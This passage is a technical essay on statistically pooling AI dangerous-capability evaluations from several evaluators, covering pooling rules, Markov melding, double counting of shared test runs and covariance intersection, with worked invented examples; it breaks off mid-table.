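The case for linear pooling rests on a theorem from the early 1980s. When there are more than two possible states of the world, linear pooling is the only rule under which the group adopts any opinion all its members share, and the pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. The second condition makes pooling simple and prevents anyone from manipulating the outcome by adding questions to the agenda. For example, A's prior gives φ a 2% chance of exceeding 0.5 and B's flat prior gives it 50%, so linear pooling gives 26%, and the analyst needs no other information from A or B. Logarithmic pooling gives 9%, which the analyst couldn't calculate from the 2% and the 50% alone.

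Dietrich and List reply that rules which respect this condition may not adequately incorporate the information behind the opinions. They also find the condition implausible for artificial events such as "snow or wind", since the group's probability for that event should presumably depend on what the members think about snow and about wind separately. Even the unanimity condition is doubtful on epistemic grounds. Two evaluators who independently reached Beta(2,8) from private pilots have together learned more than either did alone, so the pooled prior should be narrower than the one they agree on.

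In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg examine two arguments for the geometric rule, object to one and amend the other. Tammet and colleagues borrow an example from them in which two test runs give 12 failures in 20 and 18 in 20. If both runs start from the same flat prior, pooling the posteriors geometrically corresponds to averaging the samples, which gives 15 failures in 20, while multiplying the posteriors corresponds to adding the samples, which gives 30 in 40.

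In a later paper, *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) argue for multiplicative over linear pooling because it is commutative, meaning that the order of updates doesn't affect the result. In their example, a reader starts with a probability of 0.4 and reads a columnist who says 0.8. Averaging gives 0.6, while multiplying and rescaling gives about 0.73. Suppose a second columnist then says 0.2. Averaging now gives 0.4, but it would give 0.55 if the reader had read the columnists in the opposite order. Multiplying gives 0.4 in either order.

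This counts against averaging priors one at a time more than against averaging itself. An analyst who has every prior can pool them all at once with equal weights, so their order doesn't matter. But if a third evaluator's report arrives later, the analyst has to reduce the first two weights from a half to a third.

### Choosing the weights

The sum of the weights still leaves open how to divide them. In the variant with a flat prior for B, if A's logarithmic weight is w and B's is 1−w, the posterior mean is

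(22 + w) / (37 + 8w)

It runs from 0.595 at w = 0 to 0.511 at w = 1, and external Bayesianity allows every value in between. Goudie and colleagues choose their weights subjectively and keep them fixed. In *Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding*, Manderson and Goudie (2022) think no recommendation can be universal, because suitable weights depend on the submodels and the information available beforehand. They advise analysts to plot each candidate prior's predictions.

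For A and B, an analyst could ask how likely 21 or more successes in 35 attempts seemed before the tests. The product-of-experts prior gives 1%, the logarithmic prior 5%, the linear prior 21% and B's prior 42%. People who know the field can judge such a prediction more easily than they can judge an exponent. They should judge it before seeing the results, or the data will influence the prior and be counted twice.

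Weights can also come from track records. Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted theirs to about a million home loans and 73,000 used-car purchases, where they could check each forecast against what happened. Nobody has a comparable record of evaluators' priors on dangerous capabilities and the true values of φ, so for now the weights will have to be based on arguments about where the information came from.

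An analyst can also report the range of results instead of choosing one rule. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) covers pooling with imprecise probabilities, which represent an opinion as a set of distributions. In this example, the chance that φ exceeds 0.5 lies between 56% and 88% under all four rules. If a developer had promised extra safeguards whenever that chance was above 50%, it would have to add them under every rule, and the report could say so. If the promise applied only above 75%, the outcome would depend on the rule, and the evaluators should choose one before testing.

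### What a mismatched rule costs

Tammet and colleagues also used their simulated bets to measure how much growth a bettor loses by using other mismatched rules. The table gives this loss in bits per round, compared with a bettor who knows the correct probability. It equals the loss in logarithmic score, a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy.

| How the two reports arise | Averaging | Geometric, equal weights | Multiplying |
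|---|---|---|---|
| From separate evidence, with a prior of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| From two readings of an ambiguous question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| From sources that double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

Each rule is exact in one setting but does poorly in another. When the evidence is separate, averaging gives up about a fifth of the attainable growth. After 100 rounds, a bettor who averages has 1/478 as much wealth as one who knows the correct probability. On the ambiguous question, a bettor who multiplies does worse than one who always says 50%. Geometric pooling has the smallest worst-case loss of the three, which is some reason to prefer it when nobody knows how the reports arose.

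The second measure is the loss from decisions. A system must either send a possibly faulty answer for human review, at a loss of c, or release it and lose 1 if it is faulty. The best policy is to review whenever the probability of a fault exceeds c. At c = 0.5, all three rules lead to the same decisions, because each gives a pooled probability above one half exactly when the two reports add up to more than one. For instance, reports of 0.3 and 0.8 become 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63. At c = 0.2, the rules can lead to different decisions. With separate evidence, the avoidable loss per round is 0.165 under multiplication, the lowest possible with any probability forecast, and 0.182 under averaging.

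Checking how often a pooled forecast falls on the right side of 50% therefore cannot reveal a bad pooling rule. This matters for dangerous capabilities because missing one may do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard, so the sensible threshold for action would be well below 50%. The logarithmic score detects these errors. Tammet and colleagues show that the lost growth equals the extra decision loss summed over all thresholds, with the most weight on those near 0 and 1.

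These drawbacks come from pooling final probabilities, so they do not apply directly to the pooled prior in melding. New test results can outweigh that prior.

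## Computing the pooled result and what evaluators must publish

The arithmetic for A and B is easy because Beta distributions have simple formulas. An evaluator with a larger submodel usually has no formula for its posterior, only a file of *draws*, which are thousands of random values of φ and the private parameters, with likelier values appearing more often. The standard tool for producing draws is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an algorithm that moves from one set of values to another and spends more time where the posterior is high. To pool these analyses, an analyst needs a way to combine the files, and the evaluators need to publish the right ones.

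### Pooling in two stages

Goudie and colleagues use one evaluator's draws as the raw material for the next evaluator's analysis. In stage one, A analyses its own tests and saves its posterior draws. Stage two starts from any one of them, φ, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick another of A's draws at random and call it φ*.
2. Compute the ratio r = w(φ*) / w(φ).
3. Move to φ* with probability r, or with certainty if r is above one. Otherwise stay at φ. Record the current value either way.

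If B has no private parameters, the weight is

w(φ) = p_B(Y_B | φ) × p_pool(φ) / p_A(φ)

It contains B's likelihood and a correction that replaces A's prior with the pooled prior. If B has private parameters ψ_B, the sampler updates them between moves, and p_B(φ, ψ_B, Y_B) / p_B(φ) replaces B's likelihood.

Suppose A and B both used the Beta(2,8) prior and the analyst uses it for the pooled result too, so the correction equals one. B saw 9 successes in 15 attempts. A proposed move from 0.45 to 0.55 has r = (0.55/0.45)³, or about 1.83, so the sampler always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move 55% of the time. Over many steps, the recorded values converge to the correct pooled distribution, Beta(23,22), whose mean of 0.511 is higher than A's mean of 0.467. If B had instead started from Beta(4,4) and the analyst used the compromise prior Beta(3,6), the chance of accepting the reverse move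 would fall to 30%.

A's likelihood doesn't appear in r because A's draws already reflect it, so B could run stage two on its own computers without seeing A's tasks, logs or code. The sampler can also update A's private parameters by recording which of A's draws it accepted and looking up the values saved with them.

Stage two is limited because it can only choose among values that A saved. If A's tests were much more informative than B's, A's draws may be too tightly clustered for B's evidence to shift the result. If A's tests were much less informative, few of A's draws will fall where the pooled posterior lies, and the result will be coarse. The computed answer can therefore depend on the order of the evaluators, even though the melded model does not.

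### The lapwings as a check

Goudie and colleagues could test staged fitting directly on the lapwing data, because they could also fit the joint model in a single step. The ringed-bird and census submodels share four parameters, which set the survival rates of immature and adult birds and the effect of frost on each.

Stage one took 7 hours and stage two took 6.5. The ordinary joint fit took 22 hours, but the runs had different lengths, so these times don't measure a speed-up. The staged and joint fits agreed, which is the useful result. For three of the parameters, the census added little to the estimates from the ringed birds. For the fourth, the effect of frost on adults, it changed the estimate from a marked drop in survival in hard winters to a slight one. The staged sampler reproduced that change accurately. Without the fourth parameter, the test would have been weak, because a second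 stage that did nothing would have passed on the other three.

### Dividing by a prior known only from simulation

Computing the weight w(φ) involves dividing by prior marginals. An evaluator with a complicated submodel often knows these only through simulated values. Goudie and colleagues turn the values into a curve with a *kernel density estimate*, which puts a small bump on each value and adds up the bumps. They used 50,000 simulated values per submodel for the influenza study.

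Such a curve is accurate where there are many simulated values and poor in the tails, where there are few. Surprising test results move the sampler into the tails. For example, if B knows the Beta(2,8) prior only through 1,000 simulated values, there is about a 65% chance that none of them exceeds 0.7, because the prior gives φ only a 0.04% chance of doing so. Yet B's test results are 71% as likely under a success rate of 0.7 as under 0.6. The analyst then has to divide by an estimate close to zero at a success rate that B's tests make quite plausible.

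*A numerically stable algorithm for integrating Bayesian models using Markov melding* explains that the estimate is usually too low in the tails, so dividing by it makes improbable values seem far too probable. The sampler jumps to one of these values and then stays there, because the same error makes any move back unlikely to be accepted.

To fix this, the analyst multiplies the submodel by a known weighting function, such as a bell curve centred in the tail, so that the simulation produces plenty of values there. Dividing each bump by its weight then undoes the distortion. The unknown scaling constants cancel because r contains only the ratio of the prior at two points. Several weighting functions with different centres cover the whole range, and the final ratio is an average in which simulations with more values near both points count for more.

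One test used twelve studies of HIV screening in prenatal clinics, with the twelfth split off as a separate submodel. The ordinary density estimate and the new method each used 3,000 simulated prior values. With the ordinary estimate, many of the 24 sampler runs settled near a false value of 0.02 in stage one, and all of them did in stage two. The new method, with seven weighting functions, gave results close to a reference based on five million prior values. The test was deliberately hard, with a more informative prior replacing one of the original flat priors to bring the problem out.

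The other test returned to the influenza study, with 100,000 simulated values for each method. Some of the 15 ordinary runs got stuck at improbable numbers of admissions. The runs with the new method didn't get stuck, but they moved around rather slowly. Nobody knows the right answer for this study, so the test shows stability more than accuracy. The method suits link parameters with up to about five dimensions, which is enough for a single success rate but not for a separate ability in each of twenty domains.

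### Removing a prior by subtracting precisions

If the prior and posterior are both close to normal, an analyst can remove the prior with four published numbers. Write μ₀ and σ₀ for the prior's mean and standard deviation, and μ and σ for the posterior's. The evidence alone then has standard deviation s and mean m, where

1/s² = 1/σ² − 1/σ₀²

m = s² × (μ/σ² − μ₀/σ₀²)

In an invented example on the log-odds scale, an evaluator's prior has mean −1.5 and standard deviation 1, and its posterior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. The posterior precision is 6.25 and the prior precision is 1, which leaves 5.25 for the evidence. The evidence alone has a standard deviation of 0.436 and a mean of 1.5/5.25, or 0.286. Converted to success rates, the prior is centred on 18%, the posterior on 50%, and the evidence alone on 57%.

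This usually works better on the log-odds scale, because success rates cannot go below 0 or above 1 and their distributions are often lopsided. For A and B, the shortcut put the chance that φ exceeds 0.5 at 79% instead of the correct 56%. On the log-odds scale it gives 45%, which is closer but falls below a 50% threshold that the correct figure exceeds.

The formula fails when the posterior is no narrower than the prior. Suppose an evaluator with a Beta(2,8) prior sees two successes in two attempts. The posterior is Beta(4,8), whose standard deviation of 0.131 is larger than the prior's 0.121. Subtracting the prior's precision from the posterior's on the success-rate scale gives the evidence a negative variance, which is meaningless, even though the two successes are evidence.

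A posterior only slightly narrower than the prior causes trouble too. With the same normal prior and a posterior mean of −1.2, the evidence is centred on a success rate of 83% if the posterior's standard deviation is 0.95, and 97% if it is 0.97. In both cases the evidence is so weak that it would hardly affect a pooled result, but nobody should quote either figure alone.

### Evaluators who share different quantities in pairs

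Sometimes the evaluations do not all share a single φ. For example, one evaluator might measure how often a model succeeds at single hacking steps, and another how well it keeps going on long software projects. A third might run attacks on whole networks, with a submodel that contains both quantities. The third evaluator then shares one parameter with each of the other two, who share no parameters with each other.

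Manderson and Goudie extended melding to such chains. With the network evaluator as submodel 2, φ₁₂ as step success and φ₂₃ as persistence, the melded model is

p_meld = p_pool(φ₁₂, φ₂₃) × [p₁(φ₁₂, ψ₁, Y₁) / p₁(φ₁₂)] × [p₂(φ₁₂, φ₂₃, ψ₂, Y₂) / p₂(φ₁₂, φ₂₃)] × [p₃(φ₂₃, ψ₃, Y₃) / p₃(φ₂₃)]

The middle evaluator must supply its joint prior on both quantities. If it assumed beforehand that models good at single steps also tend to persist, dividing by a separate prior for each quantity would leave that assumption in the result. Logarithmic pooling can keep this dependence in the pooled prior, while the linear pooling that Manderson and Goudie propose treats the quantities as independent.

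One test of the method used 25 years of data about little owls. One submodel covers tagged birds, another the number of occupied nest sites, and a third breeding success. The nest counts alone provide very little information about survival or reproduction. With one choice of pooling weights, the chained model is identical to an existing joint model, and the staged sampler's results nearly matched the joint fit. Subtracting precisions also worked well here.

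Their second example uses data from 37 intensive-care patients. One submodel estimates when each patient's breathing failed, and another uses those times to study the effect of fluid treatment. When Manderson and Goudie replaced the uncertain times with single best guesses, the estimated effect of fluids shifted and became too certain. AI evaluators might easily take the same risk by treating another organisation's headline success rate as a known number in their own model.

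Their sampler handles three submodels well but copes poorly with long chains. Liu and Goudie replace it with *sequential Monte Carlo*, which keeps a large population of weighted draws for each submodel, merges neighbouring populations and brings in the remaining evidence in small steps. They simulated a chain of 11 submodels 500 times, and the gains were mixed:

| Average squared error | Ordinary MCMC on the full model | New sampler | New sampler with an extra inner sampler |
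|---|---|---|---|
| φ₅,₆ | 0.190 | 0.486 | 0.092 |
| φ₆,₇ | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| φ₈,₉ | 1.194 | 2.633 | 2.574 |

The large gain on φ₅,₆ came only with the extra inner sampler, which suits the volatile time series in the middle of that chain. The error on φ₈,₉ was more than twice that of ordinary MCMC because the method reweights its first-stage draws rather than drawing new ones, so it cannot correct a poor first stage. Liu and Goudie recommend the method for its flexibility, and for cases such as hospital records where privacy rules prevent anyone from analysing all the data together, but they do not claim that it is better overall than fitting the full model. They also note that melding still lacks a general form for more complex structures, for example when three submodels share one parameter and two of them share another. AI evaluations could well have this structure if all the evaluators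 estimate φ and two of them use the same agent software.

### A minimum report

The calculations above imply a short list of things that an evaluator would have to publish. It needs a definition of φ precise enough for someone else to measure the same quantity, including the scale. It also needs to publish its evidence about φ, and the best form for that is the likelihood with the private parameters averaged out:

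p(Y | φ) = ∫ p(Y | φ, ψ) p(ψ | φ) dψ

For a single success rate, the evaluator could give this function's value at 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. These 99 numbers reveal no task content, and nobody has to remove a prior on φ from them. They still depend on the evaluator's priors for its private parameters, but melding keeps those priors anyway.

If the likelihood is too hard to compute, evaluators can publish posterior draws instead, as long as they also publish prior draws. The prior draws must come from the same code, run without the data, and there must be enough of them to cover the values that the tests support. An exact formula for the prior is better than draws from it. The report should also give identifiers for tasks and runs, so that an analyst can find and correct for any overlap between evaluators.

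Current reporting standards cover much of the definition but little else that evaluators must publish. STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests in the documents that developers publish with new models.

| Needed for pooling | Closest requirement in STREAM |
|---|---|
| Definition of φ | Exact model version, item type, scoring method, active safeguards, elicitation |
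| Likelihood, or posterior draws | Summary statistics, a measure of uncertainty, number of runs |
| Prior formula, or matching prior draws | None |
| Task and run identifiers | Number of items and one example item |

An analyst with a report that fully complied with STREAM would therefore know what φ means but lack what is needed to pool it, except in simple cases where counts are enough. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the developers weren't close to full compliance. On seven of the criteria, including a full account of elicitation, none of the three reports complied even partially.

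One of their cases shows how much a missing detail can matter. On a virology test that required one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

### With raw logs, or with posteriors only

If the evaluators will share complete logs of every attempt, a single joint model is usually the better choice. The analyst then sets one prior on φ and never has to divide by an estimated density. The joint model can also include effects shared by several evaluators, such as those of using the same agent software, which melding's independence assumption rules out. With only a few hundred pass-or-fail attempts, the difficulty of fitting a joint model is not much of a reason to meld. Confidentiality is a stronger reason, as is the work of rebuilding several teams' models in one programming language.

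At the other extreme, an analyst may have only the posteriors. Blomstedt, Mesquita and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses*, offer a method for this situation. It allows each evaluator j to have its own quantity θⱼ, and treats these quantities as varying around some overall value φ:

q*(φ) ∝ q(φ) × ∏ ∫ p(θⱼ | φ) πⱼ(θⱼ) dθⱼ

Here q(φ) is the analyst's own prior, p(θⱼ | φ) describes how the evaluators' quantities vary around φ, and πⱼ is evaluator j's published posterior. An ordinary meta-analysis would use the likelihood from study j in place of πⱼ. The order in which the posteriors arrive doesn't affect the result, and the method can also make each evaluator's own estimate more precise by using the others' results.

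An earlier version, from *Bayesian inference in hierarchical models by combining independent posteriors* (Dutta, Blomstedt and Kaski, 2016), works directly with files of draws. It treats the draws as data but scales down their combined weight, so an evaluator cannot gain influence by saving more of them. In a simulation with ten small datasets, the method was about as accurate as a full joint model and took 0.29 seconds, compared with 0.49 for the joint model.

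This approach suits evaluators whose tasks are related but not identical, and it requires very little from them, but it keeps every evaluator's prior. Blomstedt and colleagues keep the priors deliberately, because in fields such as biology a study's prior may contain expert knowledge that its data lack. But if evaluators got their priors from the same source, the method counts that source repeatedly. In the invented log-odds case, every evaluator could start from the prior centred on 18% and report the posterior centred on 50%. With a flat prior for φ, adding more such evaluators would make the combined estimate steadily more certain but leave it at 50%, although every evaluator's tests pointed to 57%.

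An analyst who also has the priors can avoid this by first dividing each one out and then replacing πⱼ with the evidence that remains. This restores the ordinary meta-analysis, including its allowance for differences between evaluators. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to publish prior draws even before anyone has decided how to pool the results.

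## When evaluators share tasks or results

Dividing out the prior removes only the prior, so if A's and B's reports both include the same test results, those results still count twice.

A developer could easily give both evaluators the logs of its own runs, or B could save money by adding some of A's published results to its analysis, much as METR drew on Anthropic's benchmark scores.

### Results that appear in both reports

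Write S for the shared results, and D_A and D_B for the results that only A or only B used. A's posterior is then

p(φ | D_A, S) ∝ p(φ) × p(S | φ) × p(D_A | φ)

and B's has the same form. Their product contains both p(φ) and p(S | φ) twice. Dividing by the prior takes out the extra p(φ) and leaves the extra p(S | φ). The analyst has to remove one copy of each, and together they make up the posterior that someone would reach from the shared results alone, p(φ | S). So the correction is

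p(φ | D_A, D_B, S) ∝ p(φ | D_A, S) × p(φ | D_B, S) / p(φ | S)

If A and B share no results, p(φ | S) is just the prior, and this becomes the rule for a common prior.

In an invented variant of the running example, A and B again start from Beta(2,8) and report 12 successes in 20 attempts and 9 in 15, but five of the runs, four of them successful, appear in both reports. The published posteriors are still Beta(14,16) and Beta(11,14), and their normalized product is still Beta(24,29). Updating the prior on the five shared runs alone gives Beta(6,9), which is proportional to φ⁵(1−φ)⁸. Dividing the product by this leaves φ¹⁸(1−φ)²⁰, or Beta(19,21), with a mean of 0.475. Counting each run once gives the same answer. A had 8 successes in 15 runs of its own, B had 5 in 10, and the shared runs add 4 in 5, for a total of 17 in 30, which updates Beta(2,8) to Beta(19,21).

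An analyst who divided out only the prior would get a mean of 0.511, and would put the chance that φ exceeds 0.5 at 56% instead of 37%. The mistake exaggerates the capability here because the shared runs succeeded unusually often. It would understate the capability if they had failed unusually often, so the analyst needs to know the results of the shared runs as well as their number. If A and B disclosed only that they had five runs in common, the correct mean could be anywhere from 0.45, if all five succeeded, to 0.575, if none did.

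Lichtendahl and colleagues describe the same difficulty for forecasts of yes-or-no events. Someone who hears only the experts' probabilities can at best work out each expert's total evidence, not which part is private and which is shared. They also find that when experts share information, the pooled forecast should usually move less far from the base rate. The same is true here, where the correct mean is closer to the prior's 0.2.

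When A and B have different priors, the analyst removes both, puts back a pooled prior, and divides once by the likelihood of the shared runs, φ⁴(1−φ). In the earlier example where B started from Beta(4,4), the pooled prior gave a combined posterior of Beta(24,20). With these five runs in common, the combined posterior is Beta(20,19).

The division is exact only if both evaluators used the same likelihood for the shared runs. If A scored one of those runs as a success and B scored it as a failure, their posteriors have no common factor p(S | φ).

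With three evaluators, the analyst also has to know which runs all three used. If the same five runs are in every report, the product of the posteriors contains them three times, so the analyst divides by p(φ | S) twice. If A shares some runs with B and others with C, each overlap needs its own division. Tammet and colleagues show that combining logical proofs step by step fails for a similar reason when the proofs share premises. Once two proofs are reduced to a single number, nobody can tell from it how much they overlap with a third. A pooled result therefore has to include its run identifiers if anyone is going to add to it later.

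### How sensor networks keep track

Engineers ran into repeated information when they linked sensors. Several radar stations may track one aircraft, each computing its own posterior for the aircraft's position and passing it to the others. Chong, Mori and Chang (1985), in *Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, studied networks in which each node combines its local information with what other nodes send it. *Distributed Fusion with Multi-Bernoulli Filter based on Generalized Covariance Intersection* (2016) credits Chong, Mori and Chang with a rule for fusing posteriors that requires the posterior given the information they have in common. Sharma, Tharmarasa and Kirubarajan (2024), in *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking*, give the exact Bayesian formula, which divides by that common posterior.

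An evaluator can also mistake its own evidence for independent confirmation, as when A tells B what it found, B tells C, and C tells A. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) uses the field's names for this, "rumor propagation" and "data incest", and warns that it eventually makes the whole network overconfident and wrong.

In *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) simulated a car and a truck that both track a van and exchange their estimates. When they multiply the estimates as if they were independent, the result is good at first. As the double counting builds up, the car's estimate becomes so overconfident that new measurements get too little weight. When the van turns left, the estimate overshoots the turn. This is a single simulated run, though Forsling and colleagues call it typical. An evaluator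 who had counted early failures several times would be similarly slow to accept evidence that better elicitation had brought out a capability.

*Decentralised Data Fusion*, by Makarenko, Brooks and colleagues, compares two exact ways to prevent double counting. One, the *channel filter*, stores what has already passed along each link. Suppose A sends its posterior to B, and B multiplies it by its own posterior and later by C's. When B sends the combined posterior back, A divides it by the message A originally sent, so that A adds only B's and C's evidence. In the example, which assumes a flat prior, all three end up with the posterior that a central analyst would have reached. The method requires a network without loops. If A had also reported directly to C, A's evidence could reach B by two routes, and no single link would have a record of both.

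An *information graph* works for any network because every posterior comes with a list of all the observations behind it. Makarenko and colleagues note that these lists get too long for large sensor networks, but a list of run identifiers for a few evaluators and several hundred runs would be only a small file.

Evaluators also have an easier problem than radar operators because a named snapshot of an AI model doesn't change. An aircraft moves between measurements, and its unpredictable movements affect every tracker's error at once, so even trackers that never communicate end up with correlated estimates. For a fixed quantity, such as a capability of one snapshot, the channel filter is exact whatever the timing of the messages.

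### The same tasks, run afresh

Two evaluators can share tasks without sharing results. If A and B both run a public set such as Cybench, all their runs are new, so there is nothing to divide out. But when φ describes a wider class of tasks, their results are still not independent given φ, because both evaluators will overestimate φ if the set happens to be easy for its class.

Tammet and colleagues show how shared difficulty can matter with an example of two attempts at a task, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with an 80% chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. If the task's difficulty determines both outcomes, the weaker attempt succeeds only when the stronger one does, so the chance is 80%.

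A model with task effects makes the dependence explicit:

Y_m,i ~ Binomial(n_m,i, pᵢ)

logit(pᵢ) = φ + uᵢ

uᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Here Y_m,i is the number of successes that evaluator m records in n_m,i attempts at task i, and φ is now the AI model's logit-scale ability on a typical task in the class. The task effect uᵢ is positive for easy tasks and negative for hard ones, and τ is the spread of these effects.

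To get a likelihood for φ alone, each evaluator averages over the unknown task effects. If the analyst multiplies the two averaged likelihoods, task i contributes

∫ p(Y_A,i | φ, uᵢ) p(uᵢ) duᵢ × ∫ p(Y_B,i | φ, uᵢ) p(uᵢ) duᵢ

when it should contribute

∫ p(Y_A,i | φ, uᵢ) p(Y_B,i | φ, uᵢ) p(uᵢ) duᵢ

The first expression treats the task as having two unrelated difficulties, one for A and one for B.

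Markov melding can handle this, because Goudie and colleagues allow the link parameter to contain several quantities. A's and B's results are independent given φ and the effects of the shared tasks, but not given φ alone, so it follows that those effects must become link parameters too. Writing u for all of them together,

p_meld(φ, u | Y_A, Y_B) ∝ p_pool(φ, u) × [p_A(φ, u | Y_A) / p_A(φ, u)] × [p_B(φ, u | Y_B) / p_B(φ, u)]

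Effects of tasks that only one evaluator ran stay private. If τ is unknown, it also becomes a link parameter. The analyst also has to divide by the joint prior on φ and u, because dividing by the prior on φ alone would leave two copies of the normal distribution for each task effect. That amounts to halving τ², which makes the tasks look more alike than either evaluator assumed.

Suppose success rates across a class of tasks have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. To estimate the mean, A and B each make five attempts at each of ten tasks.

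| Tests (invented example) | Standard error of the estimated mean |
|---|---|
| A alone | 11.0 points |
| A and B on the same ten tasks | 10.2 points |
| A and B on different tasks | 7.7 points |

B's fifty runs on the same tasks barely reduce A's uncertainty, because most of it comes from which ten tasks are in the set. Even if a hundred evaluators ran those ten tasks, the standard error would stay above 9.4 points. An analyst who multiplied the averaged likelihoods would report a standard error of about 7.7 points after two evaluators, and a smaller one with each additional evaluator.

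However, if φ is benchmark accuracy on those ten tasks, the standard error with both evaluators is only about 3.9 points, and running the same tasks is the right design.

### When nobody knows the overlap

An analyst who has no run identifiers can fall back on *covariance intersection*, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997 for sensor estimates with unknown correlations. For a single quantity with normal distributions, the method takes a weighted average of the precisions:

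1/σ² = ω/σ_A² + (1−ω)/σ_B²

μ = σ² × (ωμ_A/σ_A² + (1−ω)μ_B/σ_B²)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. Fusion of independent estimates uses the same formulas with both weights equal to one.

As Forsling and colleagues explain the method, the analyst inflates A's variance to σ_A²/ω and B's to σ_B²/(1−ω), then combines the two estimates as if they were independent. With equal weights, both variances double. If A's and B's reports are copies of each other, the doubling cancels the false gain from counting them twice, leaving the original variance. Forsling and colleagues prove that, for every possible correlation, the combined estimate's stated variance is never smaller than its true mean squared error, provided A and B haven't understated their own uncertainty.

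Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, prove that no method gives a tighter bound than covariance intersection for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. For three or more estimates, covariance intersection is not necessarily the best method.

*Geometric pooling* of the posteriors extends the method to distributions of any shape, and for normal distributions it gives the same formulas. It is logarithmic pooling with weights that sum to one, which the analyst now applies to the evaluators' posteriors instead of their priors:

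p_A(φ | D_A, S)^ω × p_B(φ | D_B, S)^(1−ω) ∝ p(φ) × p(S | φ) × p(D_A | φ)^ω × p(D_B | φ)^(1−ω)

The right-hand side assumes that the evaluators have a common prior. As when the analyst pools priors this way, results that both evaluators used count once, and results that only one of them has count at a fraction of their strength. The analyst doesn't need to know which results are shared.

Pooling A and B with equal weights gives Beta(12.5,15). This counts the Beta(2,8) prior once and each of the 35 reported attempts at half weight, as if the evaluators had seen 10.5 successes in 17.5 attempts.

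| Calculation (invented example) | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that φ exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Beta(14,16) | 0.467 | 0.090 | 36% |
| Geometric pool | Beta(12.5,15) | 0.455 | 0.093 | 31% |
| Five shared runs divided out | Beta(19,21) | 0.475 | 0.078 | 37% |
| All runs treated as separate | Beta(23,22) | 0.511 | 0.074 | 56% |

In the earlier example of 12 failures in 20 runs and 18 in 20, Tammet and colleagues note that multiplication, which gives 30 in 40, is exact only if the two task sets don't overlap. When the overlap is unknown, they recommend the geometric pool, which gives 15 in 20. But the counts limit the overlap. If the duplication consists of results that appear in both samples, the samples can share at most 12 failures and 2 successes, so they contain at least 26 different runs, while the geometric pool counts only 20. An analyst with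 the raw counts can therefore rule out some of the overlap that the method guards against.

### What the caution costs

If A's and B's results are separate, geometric pooling with equal weights discards half the information in them. According to Forsling and colleagues, this doubles the variance compared with ordinary fusion. *Scalable Factor Graph-Based Heterogeneous Bayesian DDF for Dynamic Systems* (2024) also criticizes the method for "throwing out" unique data to avoid double counting.

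The error from using the geometric pool on separate attempts grows with the number of evaluators. For the ten evaluators who each saw 12 successes in 20 separate attempts, the geometric pool equals a single evaluator's posterior, so it gives a 36% chance that φ exceeds 0.5 instead of the correct 99%.

Engineers call covariance intersection conservative because it doesn't overstate certainty, which is different from being cautious about danger. Discounting the test results gives the prior more influence, and A's and B's prior favours low capability. In the table, the geometric pool gives the lowest chance of a dangerous success rate, lower even than A's report alone. An analyst who chose it to be safe could withhold a safeguard that the evidence supports.

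When φ is a single number, choosing ω to minimise the variance always means keeping the more precise report, here A's, and ignoring the other. The method does better when evaluators report on several abilities and have different strengths. Suppose A's variance is 1 for skill at single hacking steps and 10 for persistence on long tasks, and B's are the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives a variance of about 1.8 for each ability. That is twice what it would be if the reports were independent and combined as such, but much better than relying on either evaluator for both abilities.

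Sharma and colleagues propose a less pessimistic alternative based on the harmonic mean of the densities, and report that it converged faster than existing methods in a test with several sensors and targets. This method would make little difference for A and B, because their posteriors are so similar that any kind of average is close to both.

A more promising idea is to be cautious only about results that may be shared. Sharma and colleagues describe a variant, *split covariance intersection*, that separates each estimate into an independent part and a possibly correlated part. They object that nobody can identify the independent part of a radar track, but evaluators often could identify theirs from their own records. Suppose A can show that 15 of its runs are not shared with B, and B can show the same for 10 of its own. Each report then has five doubtful runs, with four successes. The analyst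 counts the 25 independent runs in full and averages the two doubtful sets, which gives Beta(19,21). This is correct if both reports contain the same five doubtful runs. If the doubtful runs are ten different ones, the analyst loses five of the 35 attempts, whereas the plain geometric pool would lose half.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Overlap is complete when several teams analyse the same data. Researchers do this deliberately in many-analysts studies to find out how much a result depends on the choice of analysis. The same overlap could arise in AI evaluation if a developer or an institute released one set of run logs and several organisations each estimated φ from it.

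*Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) combines such estimates by raising each team's likelihood to a weight, usually 1/K for K teams, so that the weights sum to one and the data count at most once. This is geometric pooling again, applied to likelihoods, and the discount is appropriate here because no team has data of its own.

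The teams do contribute something new, which is information about how much the choice of analysis matters. So the method has two stages. An ordinary meta-analysis first estimates τ, which here is the spread between the teams' answers. The second stage holds τ fixed and pools the estimates with their sampling variances multiplied by K. If every team reports the same standard error, se, the pooled standard error is

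√(se² + τ²/K)

Adding teams shrinks the second term, but the first stays the same because the dataset hasn't grown. An ordinary meta-analysis would divide both terms by K, so its estimated uncertainty would approach zero as more teams analyzed the same data.

Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed three published projects. The odds in the table measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other.

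| Question | Analyses | Data counted once | Ordinary meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do referees give darker-skinned footballers more red cards? | 29 teams | 24 to 1 for an effect | More than 1,000 to 1 for an effect |
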